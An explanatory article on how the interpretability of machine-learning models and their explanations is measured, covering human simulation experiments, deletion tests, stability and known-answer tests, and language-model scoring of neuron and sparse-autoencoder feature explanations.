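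A simulation test has to keep people from succeeding without understanding the model. They could read the answer off the explanation. LIME, for instance, reports a predicted probability, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of a case can tell what the model decided. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Participants could also ignore the model and give the answer they believe to be true, which works well if the model is usually right. To keep this from working, Hase and Bansal included as many wrong model predictions as right ones.

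The tester also needs a comparison group that sees no explanations, because participants can often predict much from examples and common sense. Finally, the tester should choose the number of participants and the analysis in advance, and preferably register both publicly, for the same reasons as in a fairness test. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, planned for 50 people in each of four groups, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy about 80% of the time. They also set ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, as the threshold for a meaningful difference, so that they could distinguish evidence of no important difference from a lack of data.

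### A worked example

Suppose the lender wants to know whether feature attributions help loan officers predict its neural network's decisions. It recruits 80 officers and gives attributions to a randomly chosen half.

1. All 80 officers study 16 past borrowers and the network's decision on each.
2. They predict the network's decisions on 20 other past borrowers, without being told whether they are right.
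3. They study the first 16 borrowers again. This time, 40 of the officers also see an attribution for each decision.
4. All 80 predict the same 20 decisions a second time, without attributions.

The network approved 10 of the 20 borrowers and refused the other 10. Half of its decisions in each group were wrong. An officer who tossed a coin would score 50% on average, and so would one who knew which borrowers had repaid but knew nothing about the network.

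| | First round | Second round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who saw attributions | 62% | 71% | 9 points |
| Officers who did not | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The second group improved by five points just from studying the examples again and having another try. The gain due to the attributions is therefore

$$(71-62) - (67-62) = 4 \text{ percentage points}$$

Reporting only that officers with attributions correctly predicted 71% of decisions would be accurate but misleading. Guessing would have got them 50%, the examples and what they already knew added 12 points, and repetition added five.

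Even the four points are uncertain. If individual officers' gains typically vary by about 15 points (their standard deviation), the standard error of the difference is

$$15\sqrt{\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{40}} \approx 3.4$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. The attributions might have helped considerably or done slight harm. To detect a true gain of four points eight times in ten, the lender would need about 220 officers in each group, which is more than many lenders employ.

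### Following a model by hand

Some experiments test people on the model itself, without any added explanation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. For a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, each person calculated the model's yes-or-no output for one input, then predicted the output after a slight change to that input without repeating the whole calculation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each task.

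| | Calculated the output | Predicted the effect of the change | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The results fit the common view that trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks. For the neural network, people's predictions about the changed input were no better than guessing, and some participants spent over half an hour on the first calculation. But the tree was shown as a flow chart and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the format. On the first task, the difference between logistic regression and the neural network was small enough to be due to chance.

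Someone can also complete a worksheet without understanding what it calculates. Slack and colleagues treat their tasks as a minimum requirement. They give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct and see how much a small change in the facts would alter it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether being able to follow a model helps people use it. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model that used two features, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about the apartments, and the models made the same predictions on ordinary apartments, so only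 the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment's price, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model's formula guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following it exactly would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

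The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, gave the same result.

The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Participants in the third experiment, who estimated every price before seeing the model, were also better at correcting its mistakes when they could see the formula. A tester who measured only simulation would have recommended showing people the two-feature formula, and might have missed that it made them worse at catching a serious error.

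### Whether explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of more complex models on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some students took a second test, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted incomes from the Adult census data. The students saw one of five types of explanation:

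- LIME's feature weights.
- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction will probably stay the same.
- A series of small changes that eventually reverses the prediction.
- A similar example from the training data, called a prototype.
- A combination of all these.

Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 63% of model outputs for reviews and 71% for the census data. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 20. Across both datasets, prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. None of the other results showed a clear benefit, and the combined explanations did no better than the single ones.

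Even the two successes are weaker than they look. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons without correcting for their number, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect about one to succeed by chance. They also attributed any improvement to the explanations, although the students were seeing the same material for a second time. No separate group saw the material twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much practice contributed.

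In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants worked with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people do only slightly better than chance. During training, participants could edit a review and watch the model's output change. Explanations still did not help them predict its output for new reviews. For a linear model, a type often considered inherently interpretable, participants who had seen each word's weight were right 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% for those who had not. For BERT, a neural network for processing text, participants without explanations were right 57.1% of the time, and no type of explanation clearly improved on that.

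Participants also had to edit reviews to make the model less confident in its original answer, and some explanations helped them do this. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed one group the words it most strongly associated with each type of review. In the test phase, when people could no longer see the words, this group reduced BERT's confidence by 24 points on average, compared with nine points for the group without explanations. But the same group correctly predicted only 55.7% of BERT's outputs. They had learned which words to change but not how the model combined all the words in a review.

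### Experiments from 2026

Nobody knows exactly how accurate an explanation of a real neural network is, which complicates most earlier experiments. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed rule as their "AI". The rule sorted curves into two classes according to whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the explanation highlighted that stretch. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlight so that it covered only part of the stretch. The 200 participants each made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it.

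| Share of the right area highlighted | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood how the AI worked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

People predicted the AI clearly less well when explanations were 70% accurate or lower than when they were perfect, while the result at 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 people scored at least 80%, and many of the others did little better than guess. When Baer and colleagues asked those 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 described it correctly, nine described a different pattern and two could not name one. Predicting a model and explaining it are therefore partly separate abilities, though some people may have found the right pattern hard to put into words. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a poor one is worse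 than none.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied explanations that a language model writes for its own answers. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, with or without its explanation, then predicted its answer to a modified question. For example, the model might be asked first whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then whether it could outrun a sports car. Accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

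*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation with no explanation. Explanations that gave a range of values that would have changed the model's decision significantly improved people's understanding of the model, but those that gave a single value, such as an income that would have reversed a refusal, did not. A lender could try giving ranges in its refusal letters, although the study found that little of the improvement carried over once people no longer had the explanations.

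### Ratings that do not match performance

People in the group whose highlight covered 55% of the right area predicted barely better than chance, yet more than a third agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Across all four groups, ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they had rated highly.

People can prefer an explanation that has little connection with the model. Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, surveyed 241 people at a university about a model that picked out reviews unrelated to a product. Participants ranked explanations written by GPT-3 above SHAP values, with average ranks of 1.7 and 2.1, where 1 is best. The SHAP values came from the model, but GPT-3 saw only the review and the model's decision, and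 wrote a plausible reason for that decision.

The danger is greatest when an explanation increases trust in a model that is wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's decisions, including incorrect ones. Ratings are still useful for some purposes, since a doctor who finds an explanation irritating may stop reading it. But *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring such perceptions and acknowledges that they can differ from objective performance or even run counter to it, so a tester should not use ratings as the only measure of understanding.

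### Answering the question instead of predicting the model

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also ran a forward simulation test, using reviews of chocolate bars. Participants correctly predicted between 70% and 76% of the model's decisions before they saw any explanations, probably because anyone can tell whether a review is about chocolate. Explanations then changed average accuracy by between −3.4 and 0.4 points. The researchers had repeatedly told participants to predict the model's decisions, but suspected that some judged the reviews for themselves instead.

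Such a result is weak evidence about the explanations, because people who ignore the model have no reason to use them. The tester can detect the problem by scoring each answer against both the model's prediction and the truth. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this in a study of bird identification, where a participant might name the right bird but fail to predict the model's mistake. The balanced sample in the loan example serves the same purpose. However, officers then practise on a network that seems to be wrong half the time, so they may trust it less than they would at work.

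### Substitutes for experts and for real tasks

Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues defend this choice for a model that predicts apartment prices, since many ordinary people buy homes and might use one. The choice is harder to defend for a system that only radiologists or loan officers will use. Experts might notice that an attribution makes no sense, or they might rely on habit and pay it little attention. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which wrong explanations impaired bird identification more for non-experts than for experts. In their own experiment, they used meaningless curves so that nobody could draw on prior knowledge. This made the comparison cleaner, but it is hard to say from the results how a cardiologist would do with a heart trace.

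Findings may not carry over from one task to another either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which a model helped people classify text. Explanations reliably helped people judge whether a text was deceptive, but made little difference when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have. The paper suggests first testing some participants without explanations to find out what information they lack, then choosing explanations that supply it.

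Simplified tasks have the same problem. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned against relying on them to evaluate explanations. People seldom need to predict a model's output as part of their work. A loan officer, for example, needs to know when to overrule the model. The apartment experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model while getting worse at correcting it.

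### Why people are still necessary

Human experiments are expensive, noisy and easy to misread, and some researchers have begun to replace participants with language models, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists tried simulated participants and found them useful for preparing a study, but stressed that the simulated answers could not substitute for human evidence.

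If interpretability means that people can understand a model, then a measurement that involves no people needs evidence connecting it to what people understand, and that evidence must eventually come from people. Experiments with people have also produced results that few would have guessed from looking at the models. For example, testing with hundreds of participants showed that seeing a model's formula, with its eight weights, could make people overlook a mistake, even though the formula seems more informative than a bare prediction.

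A failed test can be as useful as a successful one. Baer and colleagues argue that if explanations can't help people predict a simple system under controlled conditions, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the hotel review experiment is a counterexample, because people who could barely predict BERT's output still learned how to manipulate it. A lender that wants its officers to catch the network's mistakes should therefore test whether they do, even if it can afford only a small study.

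## Measuring interpretability without people

To detect a gain of four points, the lender in the last example would have to recruit about 440 loan officers, and do so again each time it retrained its network. A program could score the same explanations in minutes. Automation matters even more to researchers who study units, which are single artificial neurons or small groups of them in a network. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), 30 people judged each unit. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) that this work cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units from nine models, a tiny fraction of the total.

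### What a proxy has to show

Before replacing human subjects with a proxy, the tester needs evidence that the proxy agrees with existing human results, predicts new ones, and still does both when the models, explanations or users change.

Zimmermann and colleagues supplied the first two kinds of evidence. In the human task, people see images that strongly activate a unit and images that barely do, then choose which of two new images activates it more. The researchers replaced the person with a program that picks whichever new image looks more like the strongly activating ones. A unit's score is the program's average probability of choosing correctly over 20 tasks. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores allowed. The researchers then tested 236 new people on the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units,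 in each of two networks, that had not yet been tested on people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. The researchers also used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models.

However, a proxy can inherit the faults of the human test. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the human task with nearly uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the image that looked like the non-activating examples. In the original task, the first network scored 83% and the second 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, leaving 23 points for the first and about 26 for the second.

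### Size and type

The simplest proxies for interpretability are properties of the model itself. A tester can accept only certain types of model, such as linear models and decision trees, or measure a tree by its number of features, number of nodes (the points where it splits the data or outputs a prediction) and maximum depth, as *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) describes.

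These counts are easy to compute and repeatable, but trees of equal depth can differ greatly in difficulty. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how well a rule using a single feature could imitate each of 80 models built to follow decision trees of four different depths. It concluded that depth alone does not capture a rule's complexity. For example, a tree with four levels of questions might give almost the same answers as its first question alone.

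Shrinking a model can also change what it computes. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduced equations for financial decisions to short rules and scorecards. Its 36 respondents found the simpler versions easier, but a simple rule could predict well without making the same decisions as the original model. In the apartment experiments, the two-feature formula made the model easier to predict but did not help people correct its mistake, so even an accurate measure of simplicity may not reflect what the user needs.

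### Where an image classifier looks

A classifier may recognise a pedestrian from the pavement around them. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed a way to detect this:

1. Run the network on an image and record the probability it gives to the correct class.
2. Cover one small area at a time and record the new probability.
3. Mark as "hot" every position where covering the image pushes the probability below a chosen threshold.
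4. Calculate the share of hot positions that lie on the object:

$$M_{\text{interpret}} = \frac{|\text{hot} \cap \text{object}|}{|\text{hot}|}$$

In their example, the network has nine hot positions, of which five are on the person, so the score is 5/9, or 56%. The other four suggest that the network also relies on the surroundings. A second measure divides those five by all 30 positions on the person, which gives 17%. A high value on this measure would mean that covering almost any part of the person could cause a detection error.

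The test requires an accurate outline of each object. It also measures only location, so a network could score 100% by recognising pedestrians from their shoes. A safety engineer would find that useful to know but couldn't learn it from the score.

### Deleting the important features

Deletion tests check how faithful an explanation is to the model. The tester replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, and measures how quickly the output falls. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for five features, and an applicant scores 100.

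| Feature | Points per unit | Applicant | Average applicant | Applicant's points | Points above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts (€ thousands) | 1 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Length of loan (years) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Changes of address | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 2 |

Explanation A ranks the features by the applicant's points, so debts come first. Explanation B ranks them by points above average, so missed payments come first and debts third. If *s*ₖ is the score after *k* replacements and there are *K* features, the area under the deletion curve is

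$$\text{deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A lower area is better, because it means the explanation put the features that mattered most first.

| Explanation and replacement value | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 replacements | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A, zero | 100, 60, 30, 15, 5, 0 | 32.0 |
| B, zero | 100, 70, 60, 20, 5, 0 | 41.0 |
| A, average | 100, 96, 76, 73, 68, 66 | 79.2 |
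| B, average | 100, 80, 75, 71, 68, 66 | 75.4 |

Explanation A scores higher when the tester replaces features with zero, and B scores higher when the tester replaces them with their averages. Both describe the model correctly. A accounts for all 100 points, while B accounts for the 34 points that separate this applicant from the average one. The tester's choice of replacement value therefore determines whether the test favors an explanation of the whole score or of its difference from the average.

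In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models. Replacing features with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, as explanation A does, while adding random noise favours methods that use only the weights. The researchers also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, using over 2,000 images, and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement. A developer could therefore pick a replacement that makes their preferred method look best.

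### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing every feature with zero produces an applicant whose loan lasts zero years. The points model can handle this, but a neural network trained on real loans may respond erratically because its training data included no such case. Its output might fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted feature had little influence on the original decision. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, warn that an explanation method could exploit this by choosing features whose removal makes the input look especially unnatural.

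Insertion tests work in reverse, starting from a fully replaced input and restoring the highest-ranked features first. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. The stability may therefore reflect how the network handles such images.

More realistic replacements cause a different problem. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a program deletes the snow and fills the gap with plausible scenery, it will probably add more snow, and the prediction will hardly change. Picard and colleagues tested several standard replacements and found that those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Their own method, which designs a replacement for each network, improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. Retraining the model without the deleted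 features avoids the strange inputs, but the tester then learns about a different model.

As a more modest precaution, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement, so readers can see whether the result depends on the kind of replacement.

### Stability under small changes

Two nearly identical applicants should usually receive similar explanations. To test this, a program makes *n* small random changes to an input *x*, producing inputs *x*ᵢ, and averages how far the attributions φ move:

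$$\text{average sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

If an extra €10 of income changed the main reason given for a refusal from missed payments to a change of address, the lender would have grounds to distrust the explanation. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But a method that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would have a perfect sensitivity of zero, and a faithful explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes sharply. Measuring stability is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) found that researchers in its field measured stability less often than other qualities.

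### Tests with a known answer

A tester who invents the data can decide in advance which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generated records with 20 features, only five of which affected the label in its linear test. A formula then gave each feature's correct share of the explanation, based on the feature's weight and how far its value was from the average. For the loan applicant above, the same formula would give missed payments 20 of the 34 points, or 59%. Explanation B would be the better match, because it also measures from the average.

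For images, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so the correct explanation was the shape.

The tester knows the rule behind the data, but a trained network may have learned a different rule that produces the same outputs. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that known answers are trustworthy only when the tester also builds the model by hand. The tester then knows which rule the model uses, but a handmade model may behave differently from the trained network the lender uses.

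There can also be two defensible answers to whether a feature is important. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second reading alone contains no information about the signal, so a tester looking for informative features would mark it as unimportant, but the model does use it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) counts it as an error when an explanation marks a suppressor as important, and reports that popular explanation methods make this error even with linear models. In earlier image tests it describes, simple edge detectors that ignored the model sometimes did better than the explanation methods.

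When an attribution highlights a watermark, the model may be using the watermark as a shortcut to the answer or cancelling out its effect. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attributions alone cannot show which.

### Why the measures disagree

Measures that share the name "faithfulness" test different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the tester removes the top features, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those features, and it should be small.

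Suppose a model flags any applicant with missed payments or a low credit rating, and one applicant has both. An explanation of that applicant's flag names only the missed payments. Removing them leaves the flag in place, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation looks worthless. Keeping only the missed payments also leaves the flag in place, so sufficiency is perfect. Real data often contain overlapping features like these.

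Other measures disagree because they use different parts of an explanation. Deletion AUC uses only the order of the features. Faithfulness correlation compares the sum of the attributions in each random set of features with the fall in the model's output when that set is replaced. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calculates it from 100 such sets. If explanation A gave the features 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, its deletion score would stay the same, but its correlation would usually fall.

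A tester can't resolve these conflicts by averaging the scores. Deletion is the closer measure if the lender wants to know which features were necessary for a refusal, and sufficiency is closer if it wants a short list of facts that would be enough for one.

### Do better scores mean better understanding?

*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automatic metrics with tests involving people and found that the metrics did not represent what mattered to people. Baer and colleagues review three later comparisons on image tasks, and none found that higher scores reliably went with better human performance. But the explanations in those studies also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a real effect.

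Their own preregistered experiment, in which people predicted a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted curves, varied only correctness. They could not set a deletion score to an exact level, so they used a known answer. The peak or valley that decided the class took up 30 of each curve's 200 points, among random bumps of similar size, and correctness was the share of the highlighted area that covered it. The planned comparisons show where people's accuracy over the 20 test predictions fell:

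| Correctness compared | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% with 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% with 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

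A reduction is "meaningful" here if the researchers detected it and could not rule out that it was ten points or more. They did not correct for the five comparisons, but the three reductions they detected would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

The results suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which almost nobody worked out the rule. In the two lowest groups, no participant scored above 75%, and only six of 98 described the rule correctly, compared with 31 of 102 in the two highest. Only the group with perfect explanations rose clearly above chance during practice, and it did so by the seventh trial. Participants' ratings of the explanations were weakly to moderately related to their accuracy, mainly in that group.

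A developer who raised correctness from 55% to 70% could report a large improvement that made no detectable difference to users, while an improvement from 70% to 85% might help them considerably. The experiment can't show where a real explanation method falls on this scale, because 70% overlap does not correspond to any particular deletion score. The experiment also used one simple rule and a simulated AI that was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct account of the task. If a real model had learned a spurious pattern, a correct explanation of the model could be a wrong account of the task.

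### How people evaluate explanations now

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sample questions, so the percentages are approximate. The 11% is well above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found, but they searched a far wider literature.

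The same researchers surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35% had used quantitative metrics and 12% had run user studies. Nearly a quarter had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. One weakness of comparing explanations with expert knowledge is that an expert may reject an explanation that accurately reveals a model's bad reasoning.

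In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) adds that explanations can closely reproduce a model's predictions but still omit relevant features or give them the wrong weight. He favours using more than one measure, as do several others in the field.

Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed 11 surveys of these measures and found that papers often used the same name for different calculations. They propose that anyone introducing a measure publish a card stating which quality it targets, what it assumes, how a method could score well without having that quality, and when the measure fails. For the lender's deletion test, the card would give the replacement value and include a warning about overlapping features. It would also state that the test has no human subjects, so that nobody mistakes a good score for evidence that loan officers understand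 the model.

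## Using language models to score explanations

A program can calculate a deletion score from a list of numbers, but many explanations consist of words, and scoring those requires working out what the words imply. Since 2023, researchers have often used language models to do this, mainly for explanations of a network's internal parts, because there are far too many for people to judge. The method resembles forward simulation, except that a language model makes the predictions instead of a person.

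### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. A neuron is a unit within a layer that produces a number, called its activation, for each token. Researchers usually explain a neuron by describing the text on which its activation is high. Many neurons have no simple description because they respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

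Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. These are different from the input features of a loan model, such as income. If **x** is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder calculates

$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

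Here **z** lists how strongly each feature is active, **x̂** is the reconstruction of **x**, *f* sets most entries of **z** to zero, and the *W*s and **b**s are set during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a layer with 2,304 activations gave 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few active features. Researchers hope that each feature will match one human concept, but training doesn't require this, so they have to check.

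### Predicting activations from an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, introduced an automatic check in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages that activate a neuron, with the activation for each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some further passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
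3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is the explanation's score.

If *a*ₜ is the true activation on token *t*, *â*ₜ is the prediction, and bars mark averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are no better than chance.

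EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test passages are "They don't stop", "She won't stop" and "Please stop now", and each word is one token. The feature's activation is 8 on the first "stop", 6 on the second and 0 on the other seven words. The language model predicts 10 wherever the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere.

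| Explanation | Predictions for the three "stop"s | Score on all three passages | Score without "Please stop now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10, 10, 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "stop" | 10, 10, 10 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 10, 0, 0 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

For the explanation "stop", the top of the fraction is 93.3 and the bottom is √78.2 × √200, or about 125, which gives 0.75. Without the third passage, this overly broad explanation scores as well as the correct one. Testers usually mix strongly activating passages with random ones, but random passages seldom contain "stop". EleutherAI therefore describes the method as biased towards overly broad explanations.

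Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about one in 300) in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's post "Language models can explain neurons in language models". A low score is hard to interpret because GPT-4 may have written a bad explanation or made bad predictions from a good one, or the neuron may have no short description.

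A high score also covers only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of the same network and found that even the most confident had high error rates. Changing the neurons also had little or none of the effect on the model that the explanations implied.

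### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper tests that ask the scoring model only for yes-or-no answers:

- **Detection:** the model receives an explanation and several passages, and decides which passages activate the feature.
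- **Fuzzing:** each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

Testers often summarise the answers as an AUC, the chance that the model rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a later score, purity, the model instead rates how clearly each passage expresses the explained concept. Purity measures how well the feature's activation ranks passages that express the concept above those that do not.

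Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described particular passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect whether an explanation fits the text, but the raters did not have to predict or correct the language model's behaviour.

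On these tests, autoencoder features scored much higher than neurons. Some features still scored badly because they are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. One made the model write words about reputation, but no simple description covered the text that activated it. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such features. They change a feature's activation and measure how well the explanation fits the text the model then writes.

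All these scores depend on the choice of test passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that activates on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of passages might mention neither, and then the score would not show that an explanation naming only Socrates is incomplete.

### How much the scores depend on the test

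Researchers often use these scores to decide which autoencoder design produces the most interpretable features. In July 2026 van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined whether the scores are stable enough for that. They took features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and varied one part of the test at a time:

- the collection of text, with four options including Wikipedia and computer code
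- the random draw of activating passages, repeated five times
- the model that wrote the explanation, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

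An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score whatever the tester changed. An ICC of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
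|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
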